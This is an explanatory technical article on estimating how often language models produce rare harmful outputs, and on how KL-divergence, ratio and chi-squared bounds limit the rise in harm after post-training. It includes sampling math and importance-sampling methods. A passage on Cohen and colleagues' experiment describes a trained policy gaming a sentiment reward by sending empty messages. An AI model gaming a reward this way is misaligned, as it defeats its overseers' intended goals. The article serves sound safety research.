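# Estimating the Probability of Rare Harmful Outputs under a Pretrained Language Model

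## What is being estimated, and why counting samples fails

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers pretrain one by adjusting its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) as well as possible in a very large collection of documents. A model trained this way can produce almost any kind of text that people write, including harmful text, but it may produce a given kind of harm so rarely that nobody has ever seen it happen. Researchers have begun to estimate these small probabilities. The estimates are relevant to whether a model is fit for release. They are also relevant to the safety argument that if developers optimize a model further but keep it statistically close to the original, the new model should rarely do what the original rarely did. Using that argument requires an estimate of how rarely the original model produces the harm.

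### From next tokens to the probability of an event

The fixed model whose output probabilities someone wants to know is the reference model. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns to an output $y$ of $L$ tokens the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell}),$$

where each factor is the probability of the next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. Computing this product for one text is cheap. But any particular text of reasonable length is very improbable, and what matters is the total over all the texts that would count as harmful. Nobody can add that total up directly. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of only ten tokens, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out.

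"Harmful" also needs a rule before it can have a probability. The event is the set of outputs that count as harmful, and the judge is the classifier or language model that applies the yes-or-no test. Yang and colleagues mostly use a very crude test, whether a chosen token appears anywhere in the output, because it lets them check their answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a language model fine-tuned to grade replies to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that even "writes buggy code" could be defined exactly by giving the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code has bugs, and checking whether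 the reply ends in YES. Any of these tests defines the event precisely, but the judge's mistakes become part of the quantity being estimated.

### Three probabilities

Work on rare outputs measures three different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

The input-side probability is the chance that a randomly drawn input makes the model produce the event when the model always takes the most probable next token, so that only the input is random. For an input distribution $D$ and a deterministic model $M$, it is $\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) \in E]$, where $E$ is the event. Wu and Hilton study this quantity, with a single target token as the event, and so do Parulekar and Liu (2026) in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

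The output-side probability, $p(E \mid x)$, is the chance that the model, sampling each token from its own probabilities, produces an output in the event $E$ given a fixed prompt $x$. It equals the sum of $p(y \mid x)$ over every output $y$ in $E$. Yang and colleagues estimate this probability, as do Angell and colleagues, who call it query risk.

The average over both random inputs and random outputs, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(E \mid x)]$, determines how often failures occur in use. If this average is $\bar p$ and users send $n$ independent queries, the expected number of harmful outputs is $n \bar p$ and the chance of at least one is $1-(1-\bar p)^n$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the term aggregate risk for the chance of at least one harmful output across a given set of queries.

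The three can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that a model answers every prompt with a single token, either harmful or harmless, and users send it a million different prompts, each equally often.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer, random decoding | Answer under deterministic decoding | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | harmful | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | harmless | $10^{-5}$ |
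| 998,999 | $10^{-9}$ | harmless | about $10^{-9}$ |

The input-side probability is one in a million. The output-side probability is 0.9, 0.01 or $10^{-9}$, depending on the prompt. The average is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and most of it comes from the thousand prompts on which deterministic decoding never produces a harmful output. If the developer fixed the model's behavior on the worst prompt, the input-side probability would fall to zero, but the average would hardly change. A tester who picked one prompt at random would almost certainly get one with an output-side probability of $10^{-9}$, four orders of magnitude below the average.

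Real models show the same gap. Angell and colleagues put 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models, first with deterministic decoding and then with 10,000 random outputs per request. Under deterministic decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, which is their input-side probability if requests are drawn uniformly from the benchmark. With 10,000 tries per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. These larger percentages are roughly the share of requests whose output-side probability is about $10^{-4}$ or more, not an average of that probability. A model can therefore give very few harmful answers under deterministic decoding and still produce one for most requests when sampled many times.

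### Direct sampling and its error

The obvious way to estimate any of these quantities is direct sampling, also known as naive Monte Carlo: draw $n$ outputs, let the judge mark each one, and report the fraction that fall in the event. For the average over both, one draws a fresh input each time as well. The method has no bias. Its trouble is noise. If the true probability is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error

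$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The expected number of harmful outputs in $n$ samples is $np$, and the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on this number. Reducing the error to 10% requires a hundred harmful outputs. At $p = 10^{-9}$, that takes about $10^{11}$ samples, the figure Yang and colleagues give.

On one Nvidia A100 processor, they measured 0.0046 seconds for a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small and 0.05 seconds for one from Google's Gemma-2-2B. At those rates, generating $10^{11}$ outputs would take about 15 years and 159 years respectively. These figures are for one event and one prompt, with outputs shorter than most sentences and models far smaller than the ones people now use. Generating long answers with a large model, and having a large model judge them, would take far more computing time.

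The formula also implies that brute-force estimates have the largest relative error for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton ran $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, through pretrained transformers of one, two and four layers to get reference values for grading methods that need less compute. For a target token with probability $10^{-5}$, that many inputs yield about 43,000 hits and a relative error of about half a percent. For a token with probability $10^{-9}$, they yield about four hits, and the relative error is nearly 50 percent.

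Parulekar and Liu call direct sampling infeasible throughout the range from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, which makes sense given a limit on the number of samples. At the upper end, ten million samples would give 10% accuracy. That is a lot of computation to repeat for many events, but it is possible for a small model. Wu and Hilton allowed each method they compared 65,536 model calls, and with that many calls an event at $10^{-5}$ will usually not appear.

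A run with no hits gives a poor estimate of a rare output's probability. Wu and Hilton observe that when the probability is well below $1/n$, the mean of $n$ samples is almost always zero, whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Such a run does, however, set an upper limit. If each trial has probability $p$ of a hit, the chance of no hits in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or $3/n$. If $p$ were larger than this, the chance of at least one hit would be above 95%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications, crediting the formula to Hanley and giving it for $n$ above 30.

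A safety test with a thousand outputs and no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. Lowering that upper limit to $10^{-9}$ takes three billion outputs without a failure. That is about a thirtieth of the number needed to measure a probability of that size to within 10%, but still too many for most purposes. The calculation also assumes independent draws from the distribution of interest. If real users write different prompts from the testers', the limit does not apply to those users' prompts.

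When the event is simply that a certain token appears, we can estimate its probability without counting occurrences. We read the model's probability for that token at each step of an ordinary output and add these up until the token first occurs. Every output then contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it. Yang and colleagues used this method with roughly a million outputs per setting and obtained reference values near $10^{-9}$, with standard errors of about 1%. The method doesn't work for harm scored by a judge that reads only the finished text, because there are no comparable probabilities to add up at each step. Estimates of judged harm are therefore much harder to check, although it is the more realistic event.

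### Why such small numbers matter

One reason rare harmful outputs matter is the volume of use. By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, an average probability of one in a billion per message means two or three harmful outputs a day, and one in a million means 2,500. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries. How much this matters depends on the harm. Two or three extra insults a day worldwide would not be a catastrophe. Volume is a stronger reason for concern when a single occurrence does serious damage, as when an AI agent deletes a production database or makes an irreversible payment, two of the cases Yang and colleagues have in mind.

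The inputs may also change after testing, so an event that is rare over the test prompts can be common over later ones. Wu and Hilton stress that an adversary may choose those later prompts on purpose, but the probability can also change without an adversary. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each without trying to defeat any safeguard, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often shifted by orders of magnitude. For a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ under the most harmful rewording. The lower estimate is hard to trust because the comparison runs of 10,000 direct samples could not have confirmed anything below about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Direct sampling can check the higher estimate, which is enough to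 show that a low estimate for one wording does not carry over to another.

Optimization can also make rare outputs common, because it searches for them. Suppose a developer draws a thousand outputs from the reference model and keeps the one that a reward function scores highest. If the reward function scores a certain harmful output above all others, and the reference model produces that output once in a million draws, the developer will keep it in about one selection in a thousand. Training a model against the reward function, instead of only selecting among outputs, can raise the probability much more.

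### KL divergence and the KL budget

Developers often limit this kind of drift by penalizing distance from the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write $\pi$ for the optimized model, usually called the policy. For a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right].$$

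The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes each output than the reference model does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy produces only outputs that make up half of the reference model's probability mass, and doubles the probability of each, its divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. The order of the two models matters because the average is over the policy's outputs. Putting weight on outputs that the reference model almost never produces raises the divergence a lot, while dropping outputs that the reference model does produce raises it comparatively little.

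The divergence for a whole output equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so it tends to grow with length. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 500 tokens. A KL budget is the largest divergence from the reference model that developers allow the policy. The rarer an event is under the reference model, the more of this budget the policy must use to make it common, so the safety argument depends on how small the event's probability is under the reference model.

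The policy and the reference model in the formula are both distributions over randomly decoded outputs, so the argument needs the output-side probability for a given prompt, or its average over prompts. A published input-side probability with deterministic decoding cannot be substituted directly, even if it is accurate.

### Which model is the reference?

Safety tuning deliberately changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, so the pretrained and tuned models are different reference models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) write in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that alignment makes undesirable responses atypical and pushes them towards the tails of the output distribution. If an output has a probability of $10^{-6}$ under a tuned assistant, we can therefore infer little about its probability under the pretrained model, which may well produce the same text far more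 often. If a developer sets the KL budget relative to the pretrained model, the relevant probability is the one under that model.

Many of the experiments use tuned models. All five models that Angell and colleagues tested on harmful requests were safety-tuned. Yang and colleagues use "base model" for whatever fixed model they are studying, and state that it need not be a pretrained one. They use GPT-2 Small, which is only pretrained, and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Wu and Hilton's small transformers are pretrained, but the events they study are single tokens with no harmful meaning. Jones and colleagues come closest to covering both pretrained models and harmful content, since they tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information.

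## How a KL bound uses the probability of a rare event

An inequality gives the smallest KL divergence from the reference model at which a policy can reach a given rate of harm. It also gives the highest rate of harm possible within a given KL budget. For budgets of several nats, this maximum rate is large, and it hardly depends on whether the reference model produces the harm once in a hundred million outputs or once in a billion.

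### Deriving the bound

Fix a prompt. Let $p$ be the probability of the event $E$ under the reference model, and $q$ its probability under the policy $\pi$. The sum that defines the KL divergence runs over all outputs, and it can be split into the outputs inside the event and those outside it. Writing each output's probability as the probability of its group times its probability within the group gives

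$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|p_E) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\bar E}\|p_{\bar E}),$$

where the subscript $E$ marks a model's distribution over harmful outputs only, and $\bar E$ its distribution over harmless ones only. Yang and colleagues use this identity for a different purpose, to train a proposal that makes the event common on purpose, but it holds for any policy.

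The last two terms are themselves KL divergences, so they cannot be negative. Dropping them leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same bound from the data processing inequality, a general theorem that applying the same function to the outputs of two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here the function is the judge, which labels each text yes or no. The event in that paper is a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and the bound gives the minimum KL divergence from the reference model that a policy needs in order to reliably solve a problem the reference model rarely solves.

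This inequality is the tightest possible given only $p$ and the divergence, because some policy attains it exactly. That policy multiplies the probability of every harmful output by $q/p$ and that of every harmless output by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the two dropped terms are zero. For example, if $p = 10^{-9}$ and $q = 5.9\%$, each harmful output becomes 59 million times as probable, a log-ratio of 17.9 nats. Since the policy produces harmful outputs 5.9% of the time, they contribute 1.06 nats to the divergence. The harmless outputs become slightly less probable and contribute −0.06, for a total of 1 nat. A model that writes token by token can in principle represent this policy, since next-token probabilities can express any distribution over texts. The bound does not establish whether training would find it, and a typical policy within the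 same KL budget may be far less likely to produce harmful outputs.

If the policy produces only harmful outputs, $q = 1$ and the right-hand side becomes $\ln(1/p)$, or 20.7 nats for $p = 10^{-9}$. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves more generally that confining a policy to any set of outputs with reference probability $\alpha$ requires a divergence of at least $-\ln\alpha$, with equality only if the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within the set. The same formula gives the divergence needed to move to a persona that accounts for a share $\alpha$ of the model's outputs. Removing all harmful outputs requires only $-\ln(1-p)$, about a billionth of a nat for the same $p$.

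*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that an outcome with probability $p = 0$ under the reference model stays impossible under every policy with finite KL divergence from it. This is the only case in which a finite KL budget rules out an outcome completely. It does not normally apply to language models, because the softmax function gives every token a positive probability.

A simpler form of the bound is easier to use by hand. The terms $q \ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$ are never below $-\ln 2$, and so

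$$q \le \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

At 10 nats and $p = 10^{-9}$, this bound agrees with the exact inequality to three digits. At 1 nat it gives 8.2%, where the exact value is 5.9%. It is useless for very small budgets, because it permits a harm rate of 3.3% even at a divergence of zero, when the policy and reference model are identical. Any argument for a very low rate of harm needs the exact form.

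### What a given budget allows

Solving the exact inequality for $q$ gives the highest rate of harm compatible with each budget.

| KL budget (nats per response) | $p = 10^{-12}$ | $p = 10^{-9}$ | $p = 10^{-8}$ | $p = 3\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $1.5\times10^{-6}$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.18% |
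| 1 | 4.3% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 39% | 52% | 58% | 82% |

At 1 nat, a tenfold error in $p$ moves the bound on $q$ from 5.9% to 6.8%. The last column is the upper limit on $p$ that a million consecutive harmless outputs would support at 95% confidence. Direct sampling can establish this limit for many models, and the resulting bound on $q$ is less than twice what it would be if we knew that $p$ was exactly $10^{-9}$. Someone relying on a pure KL bound with a budget of a nat or more therefore gains little from an accurate estimate of $p$ in the range of $10^{-9}$.

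The direction of an error in $p$ matters more than its size. The limit on $q$ rises with $p$, so substituting an upper limit for the true $p$ always gives a valid, if slightly loose, limit on $q$. An estimate of $p$ that is too low gives a limit that the policy can exceed. If the estimate is $10^{-12}$ and the truth is $10^{-9}$, the limit is only modestly too low. But if the estimator missed the main way in which the model produces the harm, and the truth is $10^{-3}$, a KL budget of one nat allows $q$ to reach 22%, rather than the 4.3% calculated from the estimate. An upper limit on $p$ is therefore more valuable than a precise estimate, but it is harder to obtain, because samples give no direct information about ways of producing the harm that don't appear in them.

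The KL budget affects the limit on $q$ far more than $p$ does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that a KL penalty ensures that bad outcomes unlikely under the reference model remain very unlikely. The table supports this only for budgets far below one nat. To hold $q$ to one in a million when $p = 10^{-9}$, the budget must be about $6\times10^{-6}$ nats for the whole response. To guarantee that the policy does harm at most twice as often as the reference model, it must be about $4\times10^{-10}$ nats. The limit on $q$ begins to follow $p$ closely only when the budget is this small, comparable to $p$.

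It would also be hard to confirm that a policy meets such a budget. With $q = 10^{-6}$, nearly all of the divergence in the worst case comes from one output in a million, so an average over a few thousand samples would usually miss it. Comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at every step helps, because a shift towards a harmful token is then visible even in samples that do not contain that token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) found that an estimator of this kind greatly reduced variance when comparing GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Such an estimator would not help with a policy that departs from the reference model only after a rare opening.

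Some safety analyses use a cruder result, Pinsker's inequality, which says that $|q - p|$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses it to relate a KL limit to a change in the rate of unsafe answers. This is reasonable for the rates measured there, around 15%, but Pinsker's inequality does not account for how rare the event is. At 0.01 nats it allows an increase of 7 percentage points, while the exact inequality with $p = 10^{-9}$ allows less than a tenth of a point. Limiting the increase to one in a million with Pinsker's inequality would require a KL limit of $2\times10^{-12}$ nats.

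Developers usually control the average divergence over prompts, not the divergence on each one. The inequality still holds if $p$, $q$ and the divergence are all averaged over the same prompts, but it then limits only the average rate of harm. A policy with an average divergence of 1 nat could match the reference model exactly on 95.2% of prompts and diverge by 20.7 nats on each of the remaining 4.8%, where it would produce the harm every time. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts used to compute the divergence. Latif and colleagues computed their KL penalty with a safety instruction in the prompt and tested the model without it, and they point out that the small training values therefore don't limit the change in the test condition.

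A low probability of harm does not guarantee low expected damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward under the reference model is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, then some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The same proof works for damage in place of reward. Suppose the reference model causes damage of at least $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and a policy raises this probability to $1/t$. The expected damage from these outputs is then at least 1, however large $t$ is, but the required divergence shrinks as $t$ grows. It is about $1.3\times10^{-5}$ nats for $t = 10^6$ and about $2\times10^{-8}$ for $t = 10^9$. When damage is this heavy-tailed, no positive KL budget limits its expected value. The paper also tested two open reward models and found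 their rewards mostly consistent with light tails, so the theorem may not apply to current reward models. These experiments did not test whether the damage done by AI systems is heavy-tailed.

They also give an extreme example of how slowly the KL divergence grows as a sequence becomes rarer. A search for high-reward token sequences found one to which Meta's Llama 2-chat assigned a log-probability of about $-1340$, or roughly one chance in $10^{582}$. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat would have a KL divergence from Llama 2-chat of only 13.35 nats.

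### Bounds that follow the probability more closely

The logarithm in the KL divergence turns a factor of a billion into 20.7. Limiting the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)$ itself gives a much stronger guarantee. If the policy makes no output more than $c$ times as probable as the reference model does, summing over the event gives

$$q \le c\,p.$$

With $c = 1000$ and $p = 10^{-9}$, the harm rate is at most one in a million. This bound is proportional to $p$, so an estimate of $p$ that is ten times too low makes the bound ten times too low.

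Jessica Taylor's quantilizers have this property. A quantilizer draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of the reference distribution. If the fraction is $1/c$, every output in it becomes $c$ times as probable, and the probability of all other outputs falls to zero. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, presents quantilizers as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. According to the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, this kind of guarantee relies on the assumption that people who write a reward function may overlook some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. If the reference model often makes a mistake that they overlooked, multiplying its probability by $c$ can make it very common.

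Best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, also obeys a ratio cap, with $c = n$. The selected output can be harmful only if at least one of the $n$ draws is harmful, which has probability at most $np$. This holds for every reward function, including one that ranks the harmful outputs first. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of the selected output, which implies the same cap for each individual output.

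Earlier papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference model as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues also prove that this formula is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be much lower. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$ for any $n$. For $n = 1000$ the formula gives 5.9 nats. At $p = 10^{-9}$, a KL bound of 5.9 nats alone allows a harm rate of about 32%, whereas best-of-1000 sampling produces a harm rate of at most one in a million.

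The ratio cap is guaranteed for best-of-$n$ selection itself, but not for a model trained to imitate the selected outputs. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on such outputs, as Beirami and colleagues mention. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-$n$ can be a suboptimal way to use many samples and proposes a more cautious algorithm. A developer who needs the ratio cap may have to accept a lower reward.

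Chi-squared divergence lies between these two kinds of limit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, work with the average of the ratio itself over the policy's outputs,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which they call a coverage coefficient. In its usual definition, the chi-squared divergence is $C - 1$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

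$$q \le \sqrt{C\,p},$$

so an error of a factor of ten in $p$ changes the limit by a factor of about three. Huang and colleagues have a different problem in mind. They prove that KL regularization is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward learned from limited data, and that a chi-squared penalty, which takes a one-line change to a common training method, does better. The reason applies to rare harm as well: an average of ratios penalizes a few enormous increases far more heavily than an average of logarithms does.

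The limits can be compared on a single policy, best-of-1,000, whose coverage coefficient cannot exceed 1,000 because no ratio does.

| Known fact about the policy | Highest $q$ if $p = 10^{-9}$ | Highest $q$ if $p = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most 5.9 nats | 32% | 36% |
| Coverage coefficient at most 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| No output more than 1,000 times as probable | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

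The stronger limits are harder to establish for a trained policy. One can compute the ratio for any sampled output, but the cap must also hold for outputs that nobody has seen. An average of ratios is not much easier to check. If $p = 10^{-9}$ and $q = 10^{-3}$, harmful outputs have a typical ratio of a million and add about 1,000 to the coverage coefficient, but a hundred samples would probably include none of them. Capping the ratio at each token does not solve the problem, because the caps multiply. A cap of 1.01 per token allows a ratio of about 145 over 500 tokens.

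Training with a KL penalty limits how much more probable any output can become if rewards are bounded and training reaches the exact optimum. If a developer maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the optimal policy is proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. For $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, which would keep an event with probability $10^{-9}$ below about $2.2\times10^{-5}$. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, and a partly trained policy is not guaranteed to stay within this limit. The optimal policy also gives some probability to every harmful output that the reference model can produce. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic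 Inference* (2025) points out that, near the optimum, a developer can further reduce the probability of bad outputs only by accepting a lower score on the penalized objective.

### KL divergences in actual post-training

Published KL values come in several units, but the bound uses only the total over a whole response, or over a whole task for an agent. A per-token value must first be multiplied by the number of tokens in the response.

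Latif and colleagues report one of the smaller divergences. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, and responses averaged 750 to 790 tokens. Multiplying the two gives at most about 1.5 nats per response. They call the logged value a diagnostic rather than an unbiased estimate, because they sampled responses with altered token probabilities but computed the divergence with unaltered ones.

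Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculated the total KL divergence per response for best-of-$n$ in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper limit. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning and found that these used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization. Cohen and colleagues designed a policy whose total KL divergence could not exceed a preset limit of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

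| Policy | KL divergence | Highest $q$ from KL alone, $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO run of Latif and colleagues | up to about 1.5 nats per response | 8.7% |
| Best of 1,000, Gao and colleagues | about 6 nats per response | 32% |
| Best of 60,000, Gao and colleagues | about 10 nats per response | 52% |
| Smaller budget of Cohen and colleagues | 10 nats per conversation | 52% |
| Larger budget of Cohen and colleagues | 20 nats per conversation | 97% |

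The last column is a worst case, and for best-of-$n$ the cap of $np$ is much tighter. Actual policies can change much less than their divergence permits. In Latif and colleagues' experiment, the unsafe rate was 15.4% before GRPO training and 15.3% after it. But a safety argument cannot rest on a bound that allows a harm rate of 8.7%. An agent that writes a hundred responses in one task, at 1.5 nats each, has a total divergence of 150 nats, which is more than enough for an event of probability $10^{-9}$ to become certain.

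Divergences appear to be higher still for fine-tuned models in general. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with their base models and found a median of 0.40 bits per byte. At that rate, a 2,000-byte response would have a total divergence of about 555 nats. The divergence also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards the solutions closest to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end arbitrarily far from it.

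*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise reports smaller divergences for GRPO than for supervised fine-tuning, but it averages over the original model's outputs instead of the policy's. A divergence in that direction puts almost no limit on rare harm. When $p$ is very small, a divergence of one nat would allow a harm rate as high as 63%, because outputs that the original model almost never writes contribute almost nothing to the average.

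Per-token averages can also mislead because a policy can be nearly unchanged at most tokens and still reach different conclusions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. Yet inserting a small fraction of a trained version's tokens into the original model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy.

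Cohen and colleagues trained policies with KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats to play a teacher in a written conversation, with reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, an open model, served as both the student and the teacher's reference model. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages, which soon led the student to do the same. With 10 nats, this happened part of the time. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral predicts more empty turns once a transcript contains several. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty turns, although the divergence per token was lower.

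A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a policy to always show a behavior that the reference model shows once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent in this way even that often. They conclude that the policy was probably further from the human conversations behind the training data than from the model trained on them. Their theoretical argument is that an ideal predictor gives a small probability to people behaving in simple but unusual ways in a situation it has never seen, and a policy trained for reward can then raise that probability. The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that no computer could run, and the experiment confirms only parts of the reasoning. Still, the argument is a reason not to infer $p$ from how rarely people do something, since the $p$ in the bound is the reference model's probability and has to be estimated from that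 model.

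## Importance sampling over inputs

Importance sampling avoids the waste of direct sampling by drawing from a proposal distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the change in distribution. Wu and Hilton used it to estimate input-side probabilities. Their methods search for inputs that make the model output a chosen token, without changing the model.

### The identity

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the input distribution. Call $x$ a trigger if the model outputs the target token on it, and let $A$ be the set of triggers. The quantity to estimate is $\mu = \sum_{x \in A} p(x)$. Choose a proposal $g$ that gives every possible trigger a positive probability, draw $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from it, and compute

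$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_j)}{g(x_j)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_j \in A].$$

The fraction is the importance weight. It makes a trigger count for less if the proposal draws it too often. The expected value of a single term is

$$\sum_x g(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in A] = \sum_{x \in A} p(x) = \mu,$$

so the estimate is unbiased for any number of samples and any such proposal, good or bad.

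Suppose there are only two possible inputs, and the one that triggers the event has probability $10^{-6}$. A proposal that draws each input half the time gives the trigger a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2\times10^{-6}$. About half the draws contribute this amount and the rest contribute zero, so the average is about $10^{-6}$, the true probability. A hundred draws give a relative standard error of 10%, which direct sampling would need a hundred million draws to match.

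With a poor proposal, the estimate is still unbiased, but almost every individual run can be far from the true value. Suppose a second trigger with probability $9\times10^{-6}$ brings the true total to $10^{-5}$, and the proposal draws it only once in 100,000 times. In 99% of runs of a thousand draws, the second trigger never appears and the estimate is near $10^{-6}$, ten times too low. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate jumps to about $9\times10^{-4}$, roughly ninety times too high.

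The ideal proposal draws only triggers, in proportion to their original probabilities, so $g^*(x) = p(x)/\mu$ for $x$ in $A$. Every weight then equals $\mu$, so one draw would give the exact answer. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) proves that this is the unique proposal with the lowest variance, which is zero for a yes-or-no event. Practical methods try to approximate this proposal because it depends on $\mu$, which is unknown.

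### ITGIS: reweighting each token separately

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and deterministic decoding picks the token with the highest one. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) favors input tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. If the input distribution puts token $v$ at position $i$ with probability $p_i(v)$, the proposal does so with probability

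$$g_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right), \qquad s_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\left[\frac{\partial M_t(x)}{\partial x_{i,v}}\right].$$

Here $M_t(x)$ is the logit of the target token $t$, and $T$ is a temperature. The derivative treats each input token as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass through the model gives a linear estimate of how replacing the token at any position with any other token would change the logit.

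The scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores, so ITGIS alternates between updating the two. All scores start at zero, so the first batch of 256 inputs comes from the original distribution. The gradients from each batch update the scores through a moving average that discounts older batches by a factor of 0.9, and the new scores define the next proposal. Each batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, with weights equal to the product of $p_i/g_i$ over all positions. The final estimate is the mean of these estimates over 256 batches. It is unbiased because ITGIS fixes each proposal before drawing the batch from it.

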